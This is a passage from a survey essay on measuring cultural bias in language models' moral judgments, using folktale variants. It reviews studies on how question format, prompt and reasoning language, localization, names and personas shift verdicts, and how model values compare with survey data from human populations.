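| Traits only | Had a model write a moral from the characters' traits, without the plot | Gratitude can turn pain into promise | 4.9% |
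| Opening only | Had a model write a moral from the first tenth of the story | Desperation can turn foes into allies | 8.1% |

Five English-speaking graduates checked the options, and the researchers replaced at least one option in each of 152 fables. They also updated morals that reflected outdated values. These changes made the exam fairer but removed some of the cases in which a tale's lesson was most likely to clash with a modern model's values.

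Two further versions test whether a model's answers are consistent. In one, the model sees each option alone and marks it true or false as the moral of the story. The other replaces the correct moral with "None of the other options", so every remaining moral is wrong. A model contradicts itself if it picks one of those morals after marking it false in the first version.

| Model | Correct in the main exam | Correct when the answer is "none" | Share of wrong picks in the "none" version that the model had called false |
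| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 30% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 29% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 26% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 13% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71% | 18% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 66% | 19% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 57% | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 15% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 7% | 1% |

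The reported rate of self-contradiction among the best models is roughly 20%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best on the main test, had nearly twice that rate. A low rate isn't always a good sign, since Mistral 7B hardly ever contradicted itself because it labeled almost every moral true.

The researchers also tested altered versions of the fables. Swapping the characters for similar ones, such as a jackal for a fox, lowered GPT-4o's score only from 84.0% to 82.2%. Adding an empty remark such as "A fact is a fact" at both ends, with matching morals among the options, lowered it to 75.7%. All the changes together lowered it to 71.7%. So the model's grasp of the lesson depended little on which animals were in the story. This is mildly encouraging for a test that changes surface details, but the swaps didn't change the culture, and the researchers didn't ask the model to judge the animals.

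Multiple choice may also exaggerate the differences between models. When three of the models wrote the morals themselves, the graduates rated GPT-4o's 3.83 out of 5 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.76 and Llama 3.3 70B's 3.66. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably score higher, though they may also have memorized more of the fables.

### How much the question changes the answer

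A model's answer depends partly on the form of the question, whatever kind of answer the tester asks for. Huang (2026) measured this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million questions about 20 dilemmas and ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

A model that approves of an act should answer "yes" to "do you approve?" and "no" to "do you oppose?". Huang took the probability that a model endorses a course of action when that requires a "yes", and subtracted the probability when it requires a "no". The result is 0 if the word makes no difference, 1 if the model always says "yes", and −1 if it always says "no". When "yes" came first in the list of answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning answered "no" to nearly everything and scored −0.91, although some of its data were missing. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of that score and its place in the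 list for −0.21.

Changing the order and the words doesn't remove every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no preference for either word. But when the two answers were labeled A and B, in balanced order, it still favored the one that affirmed the question, by 0.42. Reasoning reduced only some of these biases, and newer models were not consistently better.

Ratings were much steadier. Huang had the models rate each course of action and its alternative on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with different wordings and the ends of the scale reversed. A model's stance on a dilemma was the difference between the two ratings, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The typical spread in this stance across equivalent versions of the question was 0.14, which implies a spread of at least 0.6 points in the ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

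Free-text answers also worked well. The models stated a decision in their own words, and two other models classified it. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions correlated closely with the ratings (typically 0.87). But the prompt has to ask for a decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a Reddit post with no question or instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The responses were mostly sympathy and advice.

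The form of the question matters most when a model does not strongly favor one answer. In Huang's study, the bias nearly vanished on dilemmas where the model did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that edits to a post changed 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 9% of verdicts that blamed the other person. This is a problem for a folktale test because answers are least stable on the contested acts that might reveal a cultural difference.

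Human moral judgments also shift to some degree with the order and wording of questions, according to experiments cited in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). The study asks models which of two situations is morally worse, and presents every pair in both orders.

Asking about both variants in the same words doesn't fully solve the problem, since a wording may raise the rating of one text more than the other. Suppose a tester asks about the German and Slovene Cinderellas in five equivalent ways, and the German heroine's lead is 0.9, −0.4, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1 points. The average lead is 0.2, with a standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) of about 0.24, which is no evidence of a difference. If the tester had used only the first wording, they would have reported a gap of 0.9, however often they repeated the question. A cultural difference is meaningful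 only if it is clearly larger than the variation between equivalent questions.

### Which questions suit a folktale

Ratings suit folktales better than labels do, because they are steadier than yes-or-no answers and can register small differences. But a single rating of "the story" or "the heroine" would mix several things together. For the Vietnamese tale of Tấm, who tricks her murderous stepsister into jumping into boiling water, a tester could ask for three separate ratings:

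- **The act**: How justifiable was it for Tấm to tell Cám to jump into the boiling water?
- **The character**: Taking the whole story into account, how good or bad a person is Tấm?
- **The tale's stance**: How strongly does the story present what Tấm did to Cám as right?

A model could rate the act 2, Tấm's character 6 and the tale's stance 9 without contradicting itself. The act rating is the main result because the tester can look for the same act in other variants. The character rating also reflects Tấm's patience and suffering, which differ between versions. The stance rating helps the tester check whether the tale's approval has swayed the act rating.

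Researchers should ask each question in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. After the model gives a rating, they can ask for its reasons as a clue to what it detected in the text.

The act also needs a neutral description, because "revenge" alludes to what Cám did first and "murder" implies that the act was wrong.

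## Which kinds of cultural framing change a model's judgments

With the question settled, the tester has to decide how to make a story seem to come from one culture or another. A short invented dilemma shows the options:

> Anna promised her mother that she would stay at home with her sick grandfather. While he slept, she went to a friend's birthday party for two hours, and he came to no harm.

The tester asks how justifiable it was for Anna to go to the party, from 1 to 10, and then asks again after changing one of five things:

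| Part of the framing | Change that signals China |
| --- | --- |
| Cultural markers | Anna becomes Liu Yang |
| Stated origin | The prompt introduces the text as "a story from China" |
| Language of the text | The dilemma is in Chinese, but the model still reasons in English |
| Language of reasoning | The dilemma is in English, but the model reasons in Chinese |
| Persona | The prompt tells the model to answer as a person from China |

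Each part can be on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of the dilemma. Comparing a German folktale in German with a Slovene one in Slovene changes the names and the language of the text at once, and may also change the language the model reasons in, so the tester couldn't tell which of these changed the rating.

Even a single change can add facts to the story. Chinese has different everyday words for a father's father and a mother's father, so a translator may have to decide which grandfather Anna left alone. The English version doesn't specify which, and some readers will think it matters.

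### The same questions in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked models for moral verdicts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The study now covers 13 open models, including eight Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026. The researchers scored the models by how well their verdicts matched human ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Questions | Where they come from | Average scores |
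| --- | --- | --- |
| MoralExceptQA and ETHICS | English, with machine translations | English was best on every part, with scores from 0.72 to 0.93 |
| CMoralEval | Chinese, with machine translations | Russian was best at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind |
| UniMoral | Written and judged separately in each language | English 0.75, Spanish 0.63, Chinese 0.62, Russian 0.57, Arabic 0.47, Hindi 0.32 |

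Chinese annotators supplied the human verdicts for CMoralEval, but the models matched those verdicts slightly better in Russian than in Chinese. This counts against the idea that a model adopts Chinese moral views when asked in Chinese. The gaps between languages in UniMoral are larger but harder to interpret, because each language has its own set of only 194 dilemmas, and the Hindi ones may be more difficult or more disputed.

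Farid and colleagues also counted how often a model gave different verdicts on the same question in two languages. For questions originally in English, the English verdicts differed from the Spanish ones in 18% of cases, from the Russian ones in 20%, from the Chinese ones in 21%, and from the Arabic and Hindi ones more often still. For questions originally in Chinese, the closest pair was English and Chinese, which also differed in 18% of cases.

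Some of these changes look like mistakes. In one example, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model accepted this excuse in four languages, gave no usable verdict in Hindi, and called the decision unreasonable in Arabic. Its explanation in Arabic was that the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her, which is a reason to accept the excuse. A tester who saw only the verdict might have attributed it to Arab values.

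Translation errors could also be responsible. The researchers chose a translation program after native speakers compared several, and translations of the same scenario scored as similar on an automated measure of meaning. But a measure of overall meaning could easily miss a small detail, such as which grandfather Anna left.

The models' reasons varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to classify Qwen3.5-27B's explanations. Arguments about consequences were the most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments about duty came first. They also checked whether the human annotators' values predicted the models' choices on the UniMoral dilemmas. Concern for care didn't predict those choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the moral foundations did. So the models judged differently in Hindi, but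 there's little sign that they judged more like Hindi speakers.

One of the models, OLMo-2-32B, has public training data, so the researchers could search it for passages that the model's answers repeated. Among the matching web pages with known addresses, about 97% of those for English answers were in English, and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. This fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's suggestion that different wordings resemble different parts of the training data. Only about 3% of the model's English output matched training text word for word, and hardly any of that was in the verdicts, so the matches don't show that the model copied its verdicts.

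All 13 models are much smaller than today's leading ones, which may be more consistent, although larger models are not always better. The larger Qwen3.5 models did considerably better in Arabic and Hindi than the smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in both languages than some of the smaller Gemma 4 models.

### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

Farid and colleagues changed the language of the text and the language of reasoning together. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two by adding mismatched combinations, such as an English dilemma that the model reasons about in Chinese. They used 847 English Reddit posts about everyday quarrels and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4,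 DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4, judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of text and reasoning language.

Let C(text, reasoning) be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model condemns the narrator. The effect of the reasoning language is the average size of two changes:

½ × ( |C(English, Chinese) − C(English, English)| + |C(Chinese, Chinese) − C(Chinese, English)| )

In each pair of terms, the text stays in one language and only the reasoning changes. The effect of the text's language uses the same formula with the roles reversed. Averaged over the nine models, the results were:

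| Change | English-origin dilemmas | Chinese-origin dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language of reasoning | 7.16 percentage points | 6.88 percentage points |
| Language of the text | 3.46 percentage points | 3.34 percentage points |

When Li and colleagues counted the individual verdicts that changed, the reasoning language lost its apparent twofold advantage over the language of the text. For every 100 verdicts that flipped with the language of the text on the English-origin dilemmas, between 82 and 115 flipped with the reasoning language, depending on the model. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, between 56 and 108 did, so the language of the text mattered more for several models.

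The number of flipped judgments can differ from the change in the condemnation rate because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that translating 100 dilemmas turns nine acquittals into condemnations and six condemnations into acquittals. That is 15 flips, but the condemnation rate rises by only three points. If changing the reasoning language also produces 15 flips, but with four in one direction and 11 in the other, the rate moves by seven points. A tester who averages over many folktales would mainly notice the second effect, while someone comparing two versions of Cinderella could be misled by either.

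In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and sided with them when it reasoned in Chinese, whichever language the story was in. In another, an administrator removes politically sensitive posts from a website. The model treated this as censorship when it reasoned in English and as responsible management when it reasoned in Chinese.

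Overall, language changed how severely the models judged more than which values they applied, although these examples suggest that the values differed too. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each moral foundation in a dilemma predicted condemnation, and the foundations' order of importance was similar in both languages (an average rank correlation of 0.88). Most models condemned fewer people when both text and reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. A heroine's lower rating in one language may therefore reflect a harsher standard for everyone, which a tester could detect by including characters whose conduct has nothing to do with the tale.

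The figure of about seven points also can't be attributed to language alone. The instructions used to get Chinese reasoning, such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", also assign a persona. The Chinese reasoning was shorter, and shorter reasoning tended to go with milder verdicts. Some models also didn't reason in the requested language. When told to, they nearly always reasoned in Chinese about English texts, but their rate of reasoning in English about Chinese texts ranged from 0% to 97%.

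The study tested only two languages, so it can't show whether Chinese itself makes models more lenient or whether any language other than English would. The effect also varied widely between models, with the reasoning language moving Ernie 4.5's condemnation rate by more than 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by less than three. Language can affect people's moral judgments too. Li and colleagues cite research in which bilinguals made more utilitarian choices when they used a foreign language.

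Lee and colleagues changed the language a model reasons in without assigning it a persona. They started the model's reasoning with a word such as "Primero" for Spanish and let it continue. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, this raised the average share of reasoning in the user's language from 31% to 92% and lowered the model's score by 2.17 points out of 100.

The loss varied by language, with the model dropping 6.6 points in Hindi and 5.4 in Korean but gaining 1.9 in Chinese. Each question in this test described a character's priorities and asked for the verdict that followed from them, so the Hindi drop means that the model made more errors, not that it adopted Indian values. Further training removed most of the problem, and the trained model scored two points higher than the original while still reasoning mostly in the user's language.

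### Changing the surface or changing the story

A literal Chinese translation of Anna's dilemma keeps the birthday party, while a freer adaptation might replace it with a New Year dinner that her relatives expect her to attend. The dinner sounds more Chinese, but it also gives her a duty to go, which partly changes the moral problem.

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of fitting a story to a culture. Templated localization keeps the plot and replaces cultural markers, such as the character's name and city, while holistic localization also changes the plot, setting or values. In the templated version of a story about honesty, Mark in Chicago or Biren in Bangalore gets too much change in a shop and goes back to return the extra money. In the holistic version, Mark returns five dollars to a bagel shop,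 while Biren, a tired driver in Mumbai, turns his auto-rickshaw around to return a passenger's bag.

Both men are honest in both versions, but in the holistic one Biren goes to more trouble and returns something that may be worth far more, so a model might reasonably praise him more than Mark. Folktale variants are usually closer to the holistic kind, since people who retold Cinderella changed what the characters did as well as what they ate and wore.

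Language models seem to signal nationality in stories mostly through a small share of their vocabulary. Bhatt and colleagues had five models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They trained a program to guess the nationality from the story, and it was almost always right for GPT-4o mini's stories. They then masked the words most closely tied to each nationality until the program did no better than chance. This required masking only 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini, and between 9% and 17% across the five models. Masking the same number of random words reduced the program's accuracy much less.

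After the masking, stories for different nationalities shared more of their wording, as we would expect if they followed a common template. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. But the shared wording was still a small part of each text. For GPT-4o mini, the overlap in four-word sequences rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%. Matching exact words also doesn't show whether two plots are alike, so this is firmer evidence about where the signs of nationality are than about how similar the stories are.

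The researchers didn't ask models to judge anyone, but their results suggest that a model could write many versions of one tale that differ mainly in their cultural markers. Those markers may not be neutral. When the researchers compared them with a list of known stereotypes, they found some overlap for 61 countries. For 19 of these, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average. If a model adds an offensive stereotype to one version of a story and then rates its hero lower, the rating may reflect the stereotype rather than the name or place.

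Lee and colleagues' moral benchmark, MCLASH, falls between the two kinds of localization. The researchers had a model adapt 345 English situations and told it to preserve the values in conflict, but that isn't always possible. In one of their examples, a dilemma about racism between Black and white people can become one about discrimination against ethnic minorities, which may involve a different history and different harms.

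They also dropped situations that didn't suit a culture or that the model had adapted badly. They kept 330 of the 345 situations for Malay but only 264 for Chinese. The remaining dilemmas are those that transfer easily between cultures, so the benchmark may miss some of the conflicts on which cultures differ most.

Lee and colleagues' results can't show how much adaptation changes a verdict, because their reported scores on translated and adapted questions come from different sets of dilemmas. The next step would be to give a model a literal and an adapted Korean version of the same dilemma. They also ask whether an act is acceptable from a described character's point of view, rather than asking for the model's own judgment.

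### What a name changes

Replacing names seems like the safest edit because it leaves the plot unchanged. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) tested a simple version of this by swapping the names of two central characters in each of 20 films, throughout both the English subtitles and the reference summaries. Five models then described the premise, summarised the whole story and stated its key message. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

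| Model | Change in premise score | Change in summary score | Change in key-message score | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.90 | −0.60 | +0.05 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.15 | −0.75 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.20 | −0.60 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Every model did worse on average, though only the first two results are clearly not due to chance. The models' understanding of the events declined more than their understanding of the message. This is a problem for a folktale test meant to measure how a model judges an act, because a model that has confused two characters may blame the wrong one.

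Memorization may explain part of the drop. On a larger sample of 50 films, GPT-5.6 Sol described the premise slightly better from the title and year alone (4.68) than from the subtitles (4.58). If a model has memorized a film's story, the exchanged names may contradict it. Famous folktales carry the same risk. The Vietnamese tale of Tấm and Cám also circulates with the sisters' names reversed, so a model may have learned both versions.

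Nayeem and colleagues warn that a new name can change several things at once, including gender cues, cultural associations, how common the name is, and how the model splits it into tokens. Renaming Anna "Liu Yang" changes all of these. Liu Yang can be a man's or a woman's name, and the first Chinese woman in space has that name. If the rating changed, the tester would need to try many Chinese and English names before attributing the change to the name being Chinese.

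The experiment doesn't measure the cultural effect of a name, because both names came from the same film. The models also didn't give any moral verdicts.

### Personas and placebos

A model given a persona can misrepresent the people it is imitating in a consistent direction. In another part of their study, Nayeem and colleagues asked nine models to predict the official age ratings of films in ten countries. For France, the models were right 31.6% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common French rating would have been right 72% of the time. Of their wrong predictions, 95.3% were too strict. A model answering moral questions "as a French person" might make similar errors, although predicting a film rating isn't a moral judgment.

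A persona might also change a model's answer simply because it adds detail to the prompt. Researchers can check this with a placebo change, an edit that should matter neither morally nor culturally. For example, they might compare "a person from China" with "a person who lives at number 27". If Anna's rating falls by 1.2 points with the first persona and 0.9 with the second, at most a small part of the 1.2-point fall is related to China.

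Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues used this design in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (2024), adding culturally meaningful and culturally irrelevant cues to the prompts of four models. Some questions depended on culture, such as those about etiquette, and others were supposed not to, including questions from ETHICS. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied considerably with both kinds of cue on both kinds of question, but GPT-4's did not. All four models are now obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Still, a persona experiment without a placebo is hard to interpret.

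Other parts of the framing need placebos too. Bhatt and colleagues' random masking was a placebo for markers, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's changes to the weather in Reddit posts were a placebo for small edits to a text. A good placebo resembles the real change as closely as possible. For translation, the tester could translate a dilemma into Chinese and back into English. The result has many of the same translation errors, but the model reads it in English. If it flips as many verdicts as the Chinese version does, the Chinese language probably isn't the cause.

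The table gives a possible placebo for each part of Anna's framing, and the evidence from the studies above:

| Part of the framing | Possible placebo | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural markers | Replace Anna with Emma | Tested on film summaries and story writing, not on moral verdicts |
| Stated origin | Introduce the text as "a story from a library book" | No separate measurement |
| Language of the text | Translate into Chinese and back | Moral verdicts: condemnation rates moved by about 3.4 points |
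| Language of reasoning | Keep English, but limit the reasoning to the length of the Chinese | Moral verdicts: about 7 points, with a persona mixed in |
| Persona | "A person who lives at number 27" | Moral verdicts: three of four older models also reacted to irrelevant cues |

The language of the prompt and the language the model reasons in are the two parts of cultural framing with the clearest effects on moral verdicts. If a tester gives a model the German Cinderella in German and the Slovene one in Slovene, these effects are mixed with any effect of the tales' cultures. The tester could avoid this by using English translations of both tales and checking that the model also reasons in English, though the translators' word choices could still affect the verdicts.

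## How model values compare with those of human populations

If a model rates a heroine lower once she has a Chinese name, that doesn't show whether people in China would rate her lower too. Researchers compare models' answers with surveys to find out how the answers relate to real opinion. They often call a mismatch cultural bias, but they use the term for three different faults.

### Three meanings of cultural bias

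A model's own answers may be closer to those of some populations than to those of others. The model may also give wrong answers about what a population believes, or make populations look more alike than they are.

In a hypothetical survey, people in two invented countries rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is for a girl to go to a ball behind her stepmother's back. Northlanders average 8 and Southlanders average 4. Testers then ask three models for their own ratings and for their estimates of each country's average.

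| | Own rating | Estimate for Northland | Estimate for Southland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | None | 8 | 4 |
| Model A | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Model C | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Model A predicts both countries' views exactly, but its own answers match Northland's. Model B's own answers are equally far from both countries' views. It predicts the four-point difference between the countries correctly but underestimates each by two points. Model C's estimates are off by only one point, but it predicts half the actual difference. A model that underestimates the difference between countries must be wrong about at least one of them, but a model can also be wrong about both while predicting the difference correctly, as Model B is.

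Unlike survey comparisons, the folktale test measures whether the model judges a Northland girl and a Southland girl alike. Model A might rate both girls 8, or it might rate the Southland girl 4 because her own society would disapprove of her. Survey comparisons can't show which it will do, but they show what a model can use if it tries to take a girl's society into account.

### Whose answers a model's own answers resemble

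Early studies found that models' answers were closest to those of Western populations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists several of these studies. One of them, *Which Humans?* (2023), sampled 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with World Values Survey data from 65 nations. The answers most resembled those from societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

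In 2024 Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models ten survey questions and plotted the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. This map places countries along two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four small models from Chinese developers. Two of the twelve refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were all on the self-expression side, and their average was close to the 2024 average. But they were widely scattered, with GPT-4o mini and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B about seven units apart, so the average is a poor estimate of any one model's position.

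Studies also differ on which Western population is closest to the models. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answered as a "typical person" fell in the Catholic European part of the map. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a different questionnaire and found that most of their eight models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were closest to the United States.

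Language models may lean toward American values less than they appear to. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. The researchers had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same 150 scenarios with no society named in the prompt. They also had each model estimate the average rating in every society.

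The models' default ratings resemble their estimates of how Americans would answer more than they resemble Americans' actual answers. For three of the models, the default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when Eriksson and colleagues compared the default ratings with people's actual answers in 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in similarity.

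The individualist lean may be stronger on the subjects that fairy tales deal with. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares the advice that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini gave on ten personal dilemmas in ten countries with survey answers from those countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was more than twice the average in Nigeria, but in Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype of Japan. The individualist lean was stronger on dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed on dilemmas about authority at work. Marriage and the role of women are central to Cinderella, but with only ten dilemmas, the study covers each subject with very few cases.

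### What models think other people believe

Many of the models that describe Americans' views accurately may still describe Moroccans' views inaccurately. The best-known evidence is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a paper by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the study in detail in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost.

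The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements about the six moral foundations from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimate how the average person in each country would answer, with ten repetitions per question, which produced 103,680 answers. To measure the overall error for a country, they used the distance between the two sets of six averages:

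distance = √[ (care estimate − care survey)² + … + (purity estimate − purity survey)² ]

The distance between the models' values and those of human populations was greatest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia valued the moral foundations overall, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate the importance of care and authority to people in Western countries, and to underestimate the importance of equality and purity in most countries.

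A follow-up with 4,666 people in nine countries, using local languages for both the people and the models, showed the same pattern for non-Western populations. So did a test based on a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries. The prompt language and the choice of theory therefore don't explain the result. The human samples might partly explain it, because people who fill in online questionnaires may be more educated and more internationally connected than others in their countries. All the GPT models tested are also old.

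Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, measured predictions without asking for a number. They compared how probable a model finds two opposite sentences:

Δ = log p("In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable") − log p("In Egypt, divorce is never justifiable")

A higher Δ means that the model associates the country with more acceptance. The researchers averaged Δ over five pairs of opposite terms and compared it with answers from 55 countries in the World Values Survey and 39 in a 2013 Pew survey. OpenAI's chat models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate Δ, so the researchers asked them for a rating instead.

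GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had correlations of 0.47 to 0.54 with the World Values Survey and 0.57 to 0.68 with the Pew data. Many smaller or older models had correlations near or below zero, and Llama 2 70B's were −0.33 and −0.60.

These figures probably exaggerate how well the better models capture differences between cultures, because each correlation pools countries and topics. People nearly everywhere accept divorce more readily than bribery, so a model can score well by reproducing that pattern, even if it can't distinguish Egyptian views from Swedish ones. The survey figures are also doubtful, because Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing and "don't know" answers with 0 on a scale from 1 to 10, apparently before averaging. This would make an act look less acceptable wherever many people declined to answer.

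Eriksson and colleagues avoided the pooling problem by taking one scenario at a time and checking whether the model could identify which societies accept it more. The table shows the average correlation over the 150 scenarios and the size of the estimated differences between societies as a share of the real differences.

| Model | Correlation across societies | Size of differences, compared with the survey |
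| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 47% |

A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the differences between societies. The models' estimates were much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about how cultures differ on vulgar conduct, which gives models more to learn from. The survey respondents were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

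Newer models seem to do better on broad values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares estimates by GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen with the latest World Values Survey positions of 40 countries. Average errors were smallest for Iran, Brazil and Kyrgyzstan and largest for Thailand, South Korea and Japan, which doesn't fit a simple divide between the West and the rest. Researchers have written about countries' positions in this survey for decades, so models may have learned the published results. Far less has been written about whether people in Kyrgyzstan mind someone laughing in a library, and a girl's conduct in a folktale is closer to that kind of question.

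### Differences that shrink

Even when a model knows which of two societies is stricter, it may understate how much stricter it is. The last column of the table above comes from this ratio, averaged over the scenarios:

size of differences = spread of the model's estimates across societies / spread of the survey averages across societies

The correct ratio would be 1, but all four models had ratios below one half. Within a society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so a tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain the low ratios. Earlier studies found similar results. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for all countries lay close together near the middle of most scales. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models often miss the full range of moral differences.

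Prompting in local languages helped only a little. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model, but the extra differences matched the real ones better in only two of the four models. No model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, examined a model's own judgments instead of its estimates. They asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart about whether an action is justifiable, using the surveys' exact wording in the languages used in each country. They averaged ten answers per question. For a country with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the questionnaires.

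The model's answers varied a good deal by language, but not in the way that people's answers vary by country. WEIRD countries and the rest of the world moved closer together, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The pattern depended on the subject:

| Actions | What happened to the model's answers |
| --- | --- |
| Cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares, claiming undue benefits | Condemned almost everywhere, with little difference between countries |
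| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Clustered around the views of WEIRD countries |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries |
| Political violence | More accepting than people, and more varied between countries than people's answers |

Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about the second row, where only the loss of variation is clear. They say the model is more restrictive on these subjects than people outside WEIRD countries, but also that its answers cluster around WEIRD views, which are more accepting than those elsewhere.

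The study's method also can't detect differences between countries that share a language. It uses the model's Spanish answers for Argentina, Chile and Mexico, so the model's results for all three are identical, whatever information the model has about each country. The study still adds to the evidence that when a model's judgments differ between languages, those differences don't necessarily match differences in the speakers' views.

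Models that are fluent in a language do not necessarily share the values of the people who speak it. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) told models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese. They then compared the share of imagined respondents in favour with the real share. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion more closely. Among three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, better language skills did not go with a closer match outside English.

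The newest evidence, *Clash of Languages* (2026), reports that the point models treated as politically neutral shifted with the language of the prompt on 14 topics. When the researchers grouped 16 languages by these shifts, the groups had almost no relation to a standard division of the world into civilizations. The typical agreement across 330 ways of doing the analysis was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

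### The dispute over reliability

All these comparisons depend on a model's answers being fairly stable, which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. With answers scaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or having the model reply with a number instead of words, often changed a model's average answer by more than that.

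Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original study made the model choose between saving people from two countries. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they offered four answers, each favouring one of the two countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries came out equal.

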